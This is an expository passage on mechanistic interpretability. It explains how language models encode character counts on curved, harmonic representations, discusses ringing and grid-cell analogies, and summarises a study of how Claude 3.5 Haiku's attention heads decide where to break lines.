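A network can get around this by adding a constant, which shifts every value on a line equally. Comparing two values with a dot product, as an attention head does, is harder. Suppose a head compares the current count *v* with a line width *w* and should respond most strongly when *w* = *v* + *s*. On a single axis, the dot product after the shift is proportional to (*v* + *s*)*w*, which keeps growing with *w*, so the widest line always gets the highest score. With one harmonic, the shift is a rotation, and the dot product is the cosine of 2π(*w* − *v* − *s*)/150, which peaks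 when *w* = *v* + *s*. Claude 3.5 Haiku has attention heads that use this kind of rotation to detect the end of a line.

After normalisation, an offset line can also produce a peak, since a matrix can add *s* times the line's constant coordinate to the count. But the peak is very flat. Even on the best-placed line from the previous section, missing by one count lowers the cosine by at most 0.00009, compared with 0.0009 on the plain circle and 0.022 on the two-frequency curve. For vectors of length one, the drop is half the squared distance between neighbours, so moving five times as far per count makes it 25 times larger. The extra resolution therefore also helps with comparisons.

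Most curves can't be shifted in this way. Gurnee and colleagues simulated points on a sphere that attract their near neighbours and repel the rest. The points settled into highly curved paths, but in general no matrix slides such a path along itself. Sums of harmonics can be shifted, and any curve that a length-preserving matrix *M* shifts by one count at a time must be such a sum, though the frequencies need not be whole numbers. This is because each vector is *M* times the one before it, and in suitable coordinates *M* consists of rotations in separate planes, apart from any coordinates that stay fixed or change sign at each step.

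Making values easy to shift may conflict with using the curve efficiently. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe how an efficient code gives more of the curve's length to common stimulus values, so that the smallest noticeable difference is inversely proportional to how common a value is. The code can do this by moving values along the curve without changing its shape. But a rotation moves every point on a harmonic curve by the same distance. If low counts are more widely spaced than high ones, a rotation that adds 5 to a low count will add more than 5 to a high one.

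### Scalar codes in the brain

Brains represent scalar quantities with both lines and curves. A single neuron whose activity rises steadily with a stimulus gives a segment of a straight line. A population of neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves, each most active at a different value, gives a curve. Kriegeskorte and Wei show how the width of the bells affects this curve's shape. For a cyclic quantity, wide bells give something close to a circle. Narrow bells give a curve that needs more dimensions. As two stimuli move apart, the distance between the responses to them then rises quickly at first and levels off once the stimuli activate entirely different neurons. Doubling the width of the bells halves the Fisher information about the stimulus.

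Bell-shaped tuning can also bring the ends of a non-cyclic scale together. If the tuning curves don't cover the extremes, very low and very high values both produce little activity, so their activity vectors are close. Kriegeskorte and Wei suggest that people might therefore perceive the two extremes as similar.

We can't tell from the distances between vectors which neurons produced them. Rotating the whole space changes every tuning curve but preserves all the distances, so a set of bumps and a set of waves can describe the same curve. This also applies to a language model's residual stream, where researchers may describe one count by features active over limited ranges or by harmonics. In a brain, unlike in a residual stream, each neuron can fire only between zero and some maximum rate, and every spike uses energy, so some rotations of a curve are more practical than others.

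Grid cells are the closest parallel to a sum of harmonics. Each of these neurons, found in the entorhinal cortex, a brain area involved in navigation, fires whenever a rat is near any point of a regular triangular lattice covering the floor. The lattices of neighbouring cells have the same spacing, or period, but are shifted relative to one another. Together, these cells specify the rat's position within a period but not which period it is in. *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location* (Fiete, Burak and Brookings, 2008) analyses a one-dimensional version in which each group of cells records the remainder when position is divided by the group's period.

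Several such remainders together can specify a position over a far greater range than any one period. With periods of 3 and 4, the pair of remainders repeats only after 12 steps. Five whole-number periods between 13 and 19 can distinguish just over a million positions. Fiete and colleagues consider a more realistic case, with 12 periods from 30 to 74 cm and each remainder accurate to a fifth of its period. They calculate an unambiguous range of 2,000 metres at a resolution of 6 cm.

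The code also makes positions easy to update. When the rat moves, each group adds the distance to its own remainder and wraps around if necessary, without passing anything to the other groups. With periods of 7, 6 and 5, the number 97 is represented as (6, 1, 2). Adding 4 to each entry and wrapping gives (3, 5, 1), which represents 101. Harmonics can be updated in the same way, by rotating each one by its own angle.

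Distant positions can have nearly identical codes, as with the laps of the two-frequency curve. With periods of 6.3, 11.9 and 15.4 cm, moving 108 cm from the origin leaves all three remainders below 1 cm. If each remainder is uncertain by 1 cm, the code can't distinguish that position from the origin. A network or brain can avoid such collisions by using less of the available range. In another of Fiete and colleagues' examples, the periods are 15, 17, 19 and 22, and the position never exceeds 250, so any two remainders are enough to identify it. If one remainder is wrong, all four give a position thousands of steps outside the range. Ignoring the wrong one gives a position inside the range, which corrects the error.

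In the supporting information to their paper on this kind of error correction, Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011) calculate that the Fisher information of the grid code is proportional to the sum of 1/period² over the groups. A group with period λ goes through *k* = *L*/λ cycles over a range of length *L*, so each term is proportional to *k*², as in the speed formula with equal amplitudes. If the bells have the same width relative to their period or range, the code has (*L*/λ)² times the Fisher information of the same number of neurons with a single peak each. The actual error is larger than this implies, because the code gives up some local precision to correct large errors.

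Sreenivasan and Fiete also discuss an earlier proposal to identify the cycle with one slowly rising signal. They object that such a signal would be too coarse over a large range. The slow harmonic in the two-frequency example has the same weakness, but it only has to distinguish seven laps. In Sreenivasan and Fiete's rat example, the range is 300 metres and the periods are around half a metre, so a slow signal would have to distinguish hundreds of cycles. Grid cells instead combine many similar periods.

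Reading the code also takes extra neurons, because the decoder that Sreenivasan and Fiete propose has a separate cell for each small stretch of the range. If the single-peaked code is given as many extra neurons as this decoder uses, the grid code's exponential advantage disappears, but with realistic numbers for a rat, the grid code's errors are still 40 to 50 times smaller. A transformer may avoid much of this overhead when it only needs to compare two stored counts, since a rotation and a dot product can do that without decoding either one.

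The comparison with grid cells is weakest when it comes to adding another frequency. In the theory, each group of cells has its own neurons with independent noise, so adding a group takes nothing away from the others. In a network with vectors of fixed length, adding a harmonic reduces the amplitude of the existing ones and uses two dimensions that other features could have used. Interference from one other feature can also disturb several harmonics, so they may not correct one another's errors as well as independent groups of neurons do.

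## Why do distant values on a squeezed curve interfere?

On the two-frequency curve in the previous section, counts 21 apart had a cosine similarity of 0.81 because the fast harmonic had almost completed a full turn. Most curves that separate neighbouring values sharply in only a few dimensions show a milder form of this interference. As two values move apart, the similarity between their vectors falls, turns negative and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues saw this pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of character count and derive it in an appendix. They call it ringing, the signal-processing term for oscillation around a sharp peak.

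### From a narrow band to a wave

Ideally, the vector for each count would be similar to those for nearby counts and perpendicular to all the others. To keep the algebra simple, let the 150 counts lie on a circle, with 150 next to 1, so that neighbours are 2.4° apart. Suppose that similarity falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 15 counts, or 36°, and stays at 0 beyond that.

Vectors with exactly these similarities exist in 150 dimensions. The similarity matrix *X* has a symmetric square root, a matrix that gives *X* when multiplied by itself. The dot products between the columns of this square root are the entries of *X*, so column *v* can serve as the vector for count *v*.

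The similarity of two counts depends only on how far apart they are, so each row of *X* is the row above it moved one place along. Matrices like this are called circulant, and harmonics are their eigenvectors, the lists of numbers that the matrix rescales without otherwise changing. To see why, write *f*(*s*) for the similarity of two counts *s* apart and θₛ for the angle 2π*s*/150. Multiplying *X* by the list of values of cos *k*θ gives, at count *v*,

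Σ *f*(*s*) cos *k*(θᵥ + θₛ) = [Σ *f*(*s*) cos *k*θₛ] cos *k*θᵥ

The sum covers separations in both directions, so the sine terms from expanding the cosine cancel in pairs. The quantity in brackets is the same for every count, so it is the eigenvalue λₖ. The sine of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue. The constant list, which has frequency 0, has its own eigenvalue.

Each eigenvalue determines how much of the vectors' squared length lies in that harmonic. If *t* is the angle between two counts on the circle, their similarity is

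(λ₀ + 2λ₁ cos *t* + 2λ₂ cos 2*t* + …)/150

For the 15-count band, the eigenvalues start at 15, 14.5, 13.1, 11.1 and 8.6, and all the later ones are smaller. The best approximation to *X* in a given number of dimensions, in the sense of the smallest total squared error, keeps the largest eigenvalues and sets the rest to zero. Five dimensions have room for the constant and the first two harmonics. (A sixth would take only half of the next pair, and a rotation could then no longer slide the curve along itself.)

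After rescaling the vectors to length one, the similarity at separation *t* is 0.213 + 0.413 cos *t* + 0.374 cos 2*t*. In the full sum, the higher harmonics cancelled the lower ones at every separation beyond 36°. Without them, similarity oscillates with distance. It reaches zero at 75°, falls to −0.22 at 106° and climbs back to 0.17 on the opposite side of the circle.

The numbers are rounder if the band is extremely narrow. The eigenvalues are then almost equal, and the similarity in five dimensions approaches

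(1 + 2 cos *t* + 2 cos 2*t*)/5

The similarity reaches zero at 72°, or 30 counts apart. It is lowest, at −0.25, where cos *t* = −1/4, which is about 104° or between 43 and 44 counts apart. It returns to zero at 144° and reaches +0.2 at 180°, or 75 counts apart.

The ringing persists as dimensions are added. With a third harmonic, which makes seven dimensions, the similarity reaches zero at 51°, falls to −0.23 and rebounds to 0.16. As the number of harmonics grows, the first trough moves closer to the peak, but its depth settles at about −0.22.

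Some overlap is unavoidable. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of *n*(*n* − *m*)/*m* on the sum of the squared cosines between *n* different vectors in *m* dimensions. For 150 counts in five dimensions, this is 4,350, equivalent to a cosine of 0.44 between every pair. The five-dimensional formula above achieves this minimum. About nine tenths of the total lies within 30 counts of the peak, where overlap is useful, and the remaining tenth is the ringing.

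The network can avoid the negative similarities, however, by making the second harmonic weaker than the first. For example, the similarity (3 + 4 cos *t* + 2 cos 2*t*)/9 falls to zero at 120° and rises only to 0.11 at 180°. But in this example neighbouring counts are 18% closer together, and the sum of squared cosines is 18% larger. Gurnee and colleagues describe rippled curves as optimal, which in this derivation means that they minimise squared error against a chosen similarity matrix. If false positives harm a network's performance more than confusion between neighbouring counts does, a curve with a weaker second harmonic might work better.

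### What subtracting the mean does

Researchers often subtract the average vector before they compare activations, and PCA normally does so too. This produces negative similarities even when there are enough dimensions for all the vectors to be perpendicular. For example, subtracting the average from three perpendicular vectors of length one leaves three vectors in a plane at 120° to one another, with cosines of −0.5. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses this triangular arrangement as a model of how a network might store "rock", "paper" and "scissors". For *n* perpendicular vectors of length one, the cosine after subtraction is −1/(*n* − 1), or about −0.007 for 150 vectors.

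After the subtraction, the vectors sum to zero, so the dot products of any one vector with the whole set, including itself, also sum to zero. A nonzero vector's dot product with itself is positive, so some of its dot products with the others must be negative.

For counts on a circle, subtracting the mean removes the constant term. In the original 150-dimensional arrangement with the 15-count band, this lowers the similarity of all distant pairs from 0 to −0.11, leaving a flat floor with no oscillation. In the five-dimensional formula, it leaves (cos *t* + cos 2*t*)/2, which falls to −0.56 at 104° and rises to 0 at 180°. The trough is deeper than before and the rebound is no longer positive, but the similarity still rises after falling. On a circle, subtracting the mean shifts all the similarities by the same amount and scales them by the same factor, so it cannot create or remove a rebound.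 A rise after a fall is therefore much better evidence of ringing than a negative sign.

A real character count has two ends, and counts near them have fewer neighbours, so they overlap less with the average. If we put the 15-count band on a line instead of a circle, still with 150 dimensions, and subtract the mean, a middle count has a similarity of −0.12 with most distant counts but −0.06 with the first and last. A small upturn at the edge of a similarity matrix may therefore come from the ends of the range rather than from a shortage of dimensions.

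### Points that attract and repel

Gurnee and colleagues also obtained ringing without using harmonics, in the simulation from the previous section in which points attract their near neighbours and repel the rest. It places 100 points on the surface of a sphere of radius 1, in three to eight dimensions. The points have a fixed order that closes into a loop, and each point attracts those within a set number of places along this order. Points further apart in the order repel each other with a force that falls with the square of the distance between them, except at very short range. The simulation moves the points in small steps, damps their motion and puts them back on the sphere after each step.

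In six dimensions, with each point attracting six neighbours on either side, the points settled into a curve whose similarity matrix had two rings. Gurnee and colleagues chose six neighbours to match the typical error of their probes for the character count. Shrinking the zone of attraction or adding dimensions made the curve bend more and increased the ringing. As the number of points grows and the zone becomes relatively narrower, the path approaches a space-filling curve, which winds so tightly that it passes near every point of the sphere.

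In three dimensions, the points settle into the shape of the seam on a baseball. Gurnee and colleagues note that earlier work had found the same shape in representations of colours by hue, dates of the year and years of the 20th century. Keeping the three largest eigenvalues of a circulant matrix gives a different curve, an off-centre circle whose similarity falls steadily all the way to the far side. A seam can be written as

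(*a* cos *t* + *b* cos 3*t*, *a* sin *t* − *b* sin 3*t*, 2√(*ab*) sin 2*t*)

with *a* + *b* = 1. It mixes three frequencies in three dimensions, where complete harmonics would need six. A matrix can slide this curve along itself by a quarter of its length, but not by any smaller step.

The simulation sometimes gets stuck because a tangled loop on an ordinary sphere often can't untangle without crossing itself. Gurnee and colleagues recommend widening the zone until the points form a great circle and then narrowing it, or solving the problem in four dimensions first.

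The forces in this simulation favor nearly the same pattern as the similarity matrix in the derivation, so the two results are not fully independent. Together they show that ringing does not depend on a particular formula, but they do not establish whether training a network on real data produces forces like these.

### A toy model trained on a circle

Chris Olah and Josh Batson had tried a training run two years earlier and described it in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. They were puzzled that vision models represent the angle of a curved edge with about ten neurons, each responding to a limited range of angles, when two would be enough, one for the sine and one for the cosine.

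They used the 2022 toy model, which compresses a list of features and recovers it through a ReLU, but replaced the independent features with a large number of features spaced evenly around a circle. Each training example has a random angle θ and a random magnitude *m*. The feature at angle φ then has the value

*x*_φ = *m* cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if |φ − θ|/ℓ ≤ π/2, and 0 otherwise

Each example therefore activates a bump of neighbouring features. The length scale ℓ sets the width of the bump, which extends 90° to either side of θ at ℓ = 1 but only 9° at ℓ = 0.1. A smaller ℓ forces the network to distinguish angles more finely.

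Without the ReLU and the bias, we can calculate the similarity between feature vectors exactly. The average product of two features depends only on the angle *t* between them, so the matrix of these averages is circulant. The best linear network keeps the matrix's top eigenvectors and weights them equally. In five dimensions, this gives a similarity of (1 + 2 cos *t* + 2 cos 2*t*)/5. Training a network to reconstruct its input can therefore produce ringing without anyone choosing a similarity matrix by hand.

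With the ReLU, however, Olah and Batson found that the feature vectors gathered into discrete clusters instead of spreading evenly along a smooth curve. They called this "emergent discretization" and suggested that it might be what researchers mean by features. Their note does not explain the clusters. One possibility is that merging features that are nearly always active together loses little information, while the gaps between clusters reduce false positives, as the gaps between the corners of the pentagon do. A character count stored this way would change in jumps, and the model could not distinguish two counts in the same cluster.

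Olah and Batson called the results extremely preliminary. They also warned of hints that the clusters at the smallest length scale were an optimisation failure, meaning that training got stuck before reaching a better solution. The particle simulation gets stuck too, so this is a serious worry. The note is weak evidence against smooth curves, but it shows that the result for a linear network need not carry over to one with a ReLU.

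### One value at a time

The effect of an overlap depends on whether the overlapping values are ever present together. A line of text has only one character count at a time. If the count is 42, the vector for 117 is absent, so its similarity of 0.2 to the vector for 42 adds no noise to the activation vector. The overlap matters only when a later layer measures the activation along the vector for 117 and gets 0.2 instead of 0.

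This interference barely affects a decoder that picks the nearest vector. Two vectors of length one with similarity *s* are √(2 − 2*s*) apart. On the five-dimensional curve, the vectors for counts that differ by 75 are 1.26 apart, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular vectors, and those for counts at the bottom of the trough are 1.58 apart. The vectors for neighbouring counts are 0.06 apart, so moderate noise will cause many small errors before it makes the decoder confuse distant counts.

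Ivanov and colleagues distinguish incidental interference, where unrelated features share dimensions to save space, from structural interference, where features share dimensions because they are related. A count represented on a squeezed curve has both. The overlap between 42 and 43 is structural because it reflects their order, while the overlap between 42 and 117 is incidental and results from having few dimensions.

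Large overlaps between features do little harm if the features never occur together. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a toy model on two sets of 100 features, where each input activated two features from one set and none from the other. Dot products between features from different sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very negative. Negative overlaps do little harm here because the ReLU removes the negative interference they cause. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) likewise counts overlaps as harmful to the extent that they are positive. On a squeezed curve, the rebound to +0.2 should therefore matter more than the larger trough at −0.25.

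A model's uncertain estimate can include two values of one quantity at once. Suppose the model adds half the vector for 42 to half the vector for 67. On the five-dimensional curve, the sum has a dot product of 0.60 with the vectors for 42 and 67, but 0.75 with the vectors for 54 and 55, halfway between them. A later layer would read the sum as a count of 54 or 55, although the estimate gave weight only to 42 and 67. The wide central band causes this error, not the ringing.

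### Several quantities at once

Different quantities are often present at the same time, so their interference adds up. In the survey by Shi and colleagues, the interference on any reading is at most *k*μ if at most *k* features are active, their values lie between −1 and 1, and no two directions have a cosine larger than μ in absolute value. *k* is 1 for the values of one count but may be in the hundreds for everything else in the activation vector.

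The worst case requires all the errors to have the same sign. Errors with random signs partly cancel, and *The Ball and the Box* (2026) estimates the interference on a single reading at about √(*k*/*d*) for *k* active features in *d* dimensions.

A curve occupies more dimensions than a line, so it overlaps more with other features. *Gradient Descent with Stochastic Subspaces via Persistence of Memory* (2026) states the standard result that if we project a unit vector onto a random *k*-dimensional subspace of a *d*-dimensional space, the squared length of the projection averages *k*/*d*. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap is therefore √(1/4,096), or about 0.016, with a line and √(6/4,096), or about 0.038, with a six-dimensional subspace.

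Only part of that larger overlap changes the value. A push along the curve moves the reading towards another count, while a push off the curve leaves the nearest point roughly where it was unless it is large enough to reach another lap. The push along the curve is still typically 0.016, the same as for a line, and the curve's wider spacing makes it count for less. Suppose that the longest count vector and all the other features have length one and that their directions are random. The typical error in characters is then:

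| How the network stores the count | Distance between neighbours | Error from one other feature | Error from 100 other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, centred on the origin | 0.013 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Plain circle | 0.042 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| Frequencies 1, 3 and 7 in six dimensions | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.8 |

The last figure holds only if the reading stays on the right lap. With 100 other features, the noise in each direction is about 0.16, and the halfway point to the closest competing lap is 0.51 away. Noise pushes the reading past that point about once in 2,000 readings for each competing lap at that distance.

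A count whose curve spans six dimensions can also disturb more of the other features. Principal angles describe how the subspaces of two curves overlap. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to the ones already used. A formula in *When Do Sketches Achieve Gaussian Accuracy in Randomized SVD?* (2026) implies that for two random *k*-dimensional subspaces, the squared cosines of these angles sum to *k*²/*d* on average, where *d* is the dimension of the full space. In 4,096 dimensions, this average is 0.0088 for two curves that each span six dimensions. For two lines, it is 0.00024, or 36 times smaller.

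Engels and colleagues ask how many such subspaces can fit if any two directions from different subspaces must have a cosine of at most δ. For lines, the number can grow as *e* to the power *Cd*δ², where *C* is a constant. For subspaces of dimension *k*, they prove that the number can be at least about *e* to the power *Cd*δ²/*k*², with a different constant. This bound is still exponential in *d*, but for six-dimensional subspaces the *k*² term divides the exponent by 36.

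The proof builds each subspace from *k* nearly perpendicular vectors and assumes the worst case, in which all their overlaps add up. To guarantee a cosine below 0.1 between two six-dimensional subspaces, it needs individual vectors with cosines below about 0.015. Engels and colleagues' upper bound on the number of subspaces that fit is exponentially larger than this lower bound, so the extra dimensions could reduce that number by much less than the proof implies. They suggest that if the lower bound is close to the truth, models would benefit greatly from fitting each feature into as few dimensions as possible. They add that many features may need only one dimension, which would leave more room for the few curves.

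### How softmax and thresholds suppress weak matches

An attention head turns its scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the difference between two scores determines the ratio between their weights. According to Gurnee and colleagues, softmax protects Claude 3.5 Haiku's line-break heads from ringing.

The amount of protection depends on the range of the scores. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in each attention head of two Gemma language models processing about 4,000 tokens of code. The average gap was 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one. Similarity on the five-dimensional curve ranges from −0.25 to 1. If we scale this range to a score gap of 5.7, a perfect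 match scores 3.6 more than a count on the far side of the circle and receives about 38 times as much weight. One false match would therefore have little effect, but about 38 of them would together receive as much weight as the true match.

For this reason, softmax becomes less reliable as the context gets longer. A lemma in *Sessa*, a 2026 paper on attention, shows that the best match receives at least 90% of the weight if its score leads every other item's by the natural logarithm of ten times the number of competitors. That lead is 5.9 for 38 competitors and 10.6 for 3,999. Veličković and colleagues prove that if the gap between the highest and lowest scores is bounded, the weight on any one item must shrink towards zero as the number of items grows. With a gap of 5.8, no token out of 4,000 can receive more than about 8%. Some heads are much sharper than this. The largest gap in the bigger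 Gemma model was 32.7, and a model can widen the gap with larger query and key weights.

A head that attends only to line breaks has far fewer tokens to weight, so it is more likely to fail because no true match exists. Softmax weights add up to one, so if every earlier line is 120 characters long and the current count is 45, a weak match with a score of +0.2 can get the most weight unless another token, such as the first one in the text, scores higher. Softmax also does little to separate neighbouring counts. At the score range used above, a count 11 places from the best match still receives 40% as much weight.

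A neuron can instead subtract a threshold and apply a ReLU. On the five-dimensional curve, a threshold of 0.2 removes the false response on the far side, so the neuron responds to counts within 25 of the one that activates it most. The threshold also weakens the correct response, as with the pentagon. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) examines a network in which training reduced the output of every active feature to about 81% of its proper size, which limited the false signals on the inactive ones.

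Two neurons together can restore the full response. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) uses a function built from two ReLUs that turns anything below 1/3 into 0 and anything above 2/3 into 1. It would turn a false response of 0.2 into 0, but only if other interference adds less than about 0.13. With 100 other features of length one in 4,096 dimensions, the typical interference is 0.16, so the false response would exceed 1/3 about a fifth of the time. The function can also fail when two active features share neurons.

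Whether a fixed threshold works also depends on the length of the count vector. If the vector becomes three times as long, the false response grows from 0.2 to 0.6 and rises above the threshold. If the vector shrinks to a quarter of its length, the correct response falls to 0.25, below the threshold, and the function returns 0. Normalisation limits these changes but doesn't remove them, because it fixes only the length of the whole activation vector.

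## How does a large language model store a character count?

To end a line in the right place, a language model has to compute how many characters the line already has, how long the document's lines are, and whether the next word will fit. Its input is a sequence of tokens with no lengths attached, but models learn the skill anyway because fixed-width text is common in source code, email archives and court rulings. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that clustered the abilities of a very small model (70 million parameters), with line breaking among the top 400 clusters.

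A study first published in October 2025 traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line. The main example is a passage about choosing a metal, wrapped at 50 characters. Its last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum". With the space before it, that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model starts a new line. If the prompt gives the atomic number as 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which would bring the line to only 46 characters, so the model writes it on the same line.

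For broader measurements, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the line breaks in varied prose with new ones at the last word boundary within a fixed width. They used 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

They began with linear probes and patching, which went poorly because they didn't yet know which quantities to look for. For example, they had not separated the count on the current line from the width of the document's lines. They made progress with a 10-million-feature crosscoder, a relative of the SAE whose dictionary covers several layers. They used it to draw an attribution graph, a map of which features influence which others on a single prompt. In the graph for the aluminum prompt, features for the current count and for the line width feed into features for the number of characters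 remaining. These combine with features for the next word to make a line break more likely.

### Ten features along one curve

Ten of the crosscoder's features track the character count. Each responds to its own range of counts, and neighbouring ranges overlap. On the last word of the aluminum line, for example, one active feature covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and another roughly 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings.

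As the count rises, one feature fades while the next grows stronger, which suggested that the features were approximating a continuous curve. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this curve by averaging the layer-2 activation vectors of all tokens with the same count. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among the resulting 150 mean vectors. The curve resembles a helix in the first three components and has a more complicated twist in the next three. The ten features alone reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

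Averaging hides the variation between tokens that have the same count, so the 95% describes the mean vectors and not individual activations. A better guide to the noise comes from a set of 150 probes, one for each possible count, that Gurnee and colleagues trained on individual activations after layer 1. Their root-mean-square error was 5 characters, slightly more than the length of an average token. (A single linear probe also did well, with an *R*² of 0.985, but that doesn't show that the count lies along a line.)

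The mean vectors, the probes and the feature directions all show ringing, which appears in the similarity matrix as faint extra bands on either side of the diagonal. Gurnee and colleagues compared probes trained after each of the first four layers and found that the central peak narrowed with depth while the secondary peaks rose. This fits the derivation in the previous section, where narrowing the band without adding dimensions strengthens the ringing.

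The curve is also close to a sum of harmonics, which explain at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components. Some gap is expected, since plain harmonics space all counts equally and the model's ranges widen.

Two experiments test whether the model uses the six-dimensional subspace. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues set the activations in the leading components to zero at one early layer, and removed a random subspace of the same size for comparison. Zeroing the leading components made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and changed them little elsewhere. Zeroing a subspace can also destroy other features stored there in superposition, but the damage was mostly limited to line breaks, which suggests that the model uses these dimensions mainly for the count.

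The second experiment moves the count instead of deleting it. On the aluminum prompt, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the mean vector for the true count from the activation vector and added the mean vector for another count:

*h*_patched = *h* − μ_true + μ_new

They did this in three neighbouring early layers and on the last two tokens, keeping the two counts consistent with each other. Patching only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This is stronger evidence than the deletion because the model responded to the new value. However, the detailed test uses a single prompt.

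### How attention heads build the count

The token embeddings, the model's initial vectors, already contain information about token length. Gurnee and colleagues fitted probes for lengths from 1 to 14 characters and found them arranged roughly in a circle, with an oscillation in a third dimension. The first three principal components captured 70% of the variance. To get the character count, the model has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break.

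Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads affect the count about four times as much as the feed-forward layers do, so their study concentrates on attention. In principle, one head could write a vector whose length grows in proportion to the count. This would represent the count along a dedicated direction, with the problems of range and spacing described earlier.

Claude 3.5 Haiku relies mainly on five attention heads in its first layer (layer 0) to compute the character count. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends to the preceding newline token, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The heads switch at different points in the line.

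For instance, one head attends to the newline for about four tokens and then to roughly the last four to eight tokens. Tokens in this text typically have about four characters, so while the head attends only to the newline, it writes an estimate of around 4 × 4 = 16 characters. If the newline has dropped out of a window of eight tokens, the line must have at least 12 tokens, and the head writes an estimate of around 48. It then adjusts the estimate up if the tokens it attends to are longer than average and down if they are shorter.

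The output of each of these heads lies nearly along a single ray, but their sum is curved because the heads change their output over different parts of the line of text. Suppose one head's output moves along its ray between the 4th and 12th tokens and then stays constant, while another's moves along a different ray between the 10th and 20th. The sum moves first in one direction and then turns towards the other. With more heads, the path can turn more often.

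A single attention head can add little curvature to the representation of the count, because its output is a weighted sum of its inputs passed through a matrix and is limited by the curvature of those inputs. The heads in layer 1 receive curved inputs from layer 0 and produce curved outputs. They repeat the calculation using layer 0's estimate and produce a more precise one. The five main heads in layer 0 predict the count with an *R*² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers together reach 0.97.

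### Finding the end of the line

The model also needs the line width, which it stores at each newline token as a count of the characters since the previous newline. This count lies on a curve like the one for the current line, but a partly different set of attention heads computes it. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the usual method of attending to the previous newline has to be modified when the current token is itself a newline.

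The model compares the character count with the line width using attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. A boundary head's query comes from the current token and carries the count, while its key comes from an earlier newline and carries the width. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the residual stream, the probe vector for a count is most similar to the one for the same width, but their cosine is only about 0.25, so the two curves lie largely in different dimensions. After the head's query and key matrices act on these vectors, the best matches have a cosine close to 1, and each count matches a slightly larger width.

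The rotation described earlier produces this shift, or offset. A head with an offset of 8 attends most strongly to the newline when the line is 8 characters from full, whatever the line width. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern. The method also works for other separators, such as double newlines or the vertical bars in a table, because the head compares lengths separately from copying information about the separator.

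A single boundary head can't give a precise distance to the end of the line, because its response rises to a peak and falls again, so 5 and 17 characters remaining can produce similar outputs. The model combines several heads with different offsets, usually about three in a layer. In the layer that Gurnee and colleagues examined most closely, one head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, another's when 10 to 20 remain, and the third's when 5 to 15 remain. Each output is nearly one-dimensional, but their sum traces a curve on which the different distances are evenly spaced.

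This new curve needs fewer dimensions than the curve for the character count because it covers a smaller range and so has fewer values to separate. Two principal components capture 92% of its variance over the range studied, distances below 40 characters. Gurnee and colleagues repeated both earlier experiments on this two-dimensional subspace. As before, deleting the subspace mainly affected the prediction of line breaks, and changing the number of characters remaining that it encoded changed the model's decision on the aluminum prompt.

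### Deciding whether the next word fits

About 90% of the way through its layers, the model compares the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word. The comparison is simple because the two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and their curves bend only moderately. On a plot with characters remaining on the horizontal axis and word length on the vertical axis, the words that don't fit would all lie above a diagonal line. If both quantities used the same direction with the same sign, their sum would be the same for a nine-character word with three characters remaining as for a three-character word with nine remaining.

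Gurnee and colleagues used the mean vectors for 1 to 15 characters to find a separating plane, then tested it on individual activations. Its AUC was 0.91, meaning that 91% of the time, a random position where the line should break scored higher than a random position where it shouldn't. Some errors come from reducing the activations to three dimensions. Others arise because the test used the length of the word that actually came next, while the model had to predict that word.

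The crosscoder has features for the outcome of this comparison. The most influential feature in the aluminum graph activates when the next word would run past the end of the line. It raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two main inputs are a feature that predicts "aluminum" and one that activates near the end of the line. Other features suppress the newline when the next word just fits.

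A more general method would take the probability of every word that is too long and transfer it to the newline. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by comparing the model's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without line breaks. The two sets of probabilities differed too much for a simple transfer to explain.

### Misleading the count

If the heads count from the last newline, text that draws their attention away from it should disrupt the count. Gurnee and colleagues searched other kinds of text for such cases and found that some counting heads attend to the string "@@". In git diffs, which list changes to code, this string marks a place where it may make sense to restart the count.

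Gurnee and colleagues then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length. The heads attended to it as well as to the previous newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. They compare the effect to a visual illusion, since a person would have no reason to treat the string as a new starting point for the count.

Many insertions might have had the same effect simply by making the text strange, so the researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most lowered the probability of a newline somewhat from 0.79 but left it as the top prediction. A few, mostly code symbols or separators such as ">>", "}}" and "||", disrupted the prediction badly. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more. This correlation supports the proposed mechanism, although strings that look like code may also affect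 the prediction in other ways.

Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the model combines the lengths of earlier lines into one width. It could use the longest line or an average that gives more weight to recent lines. They also haven't worked out how it handles uncertainty about the count, documents whose line width changes, words made of several tokens, or several plausible next words with different lengths. The separating plane accounts for only part of the final decision.

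### Reproductions in open models

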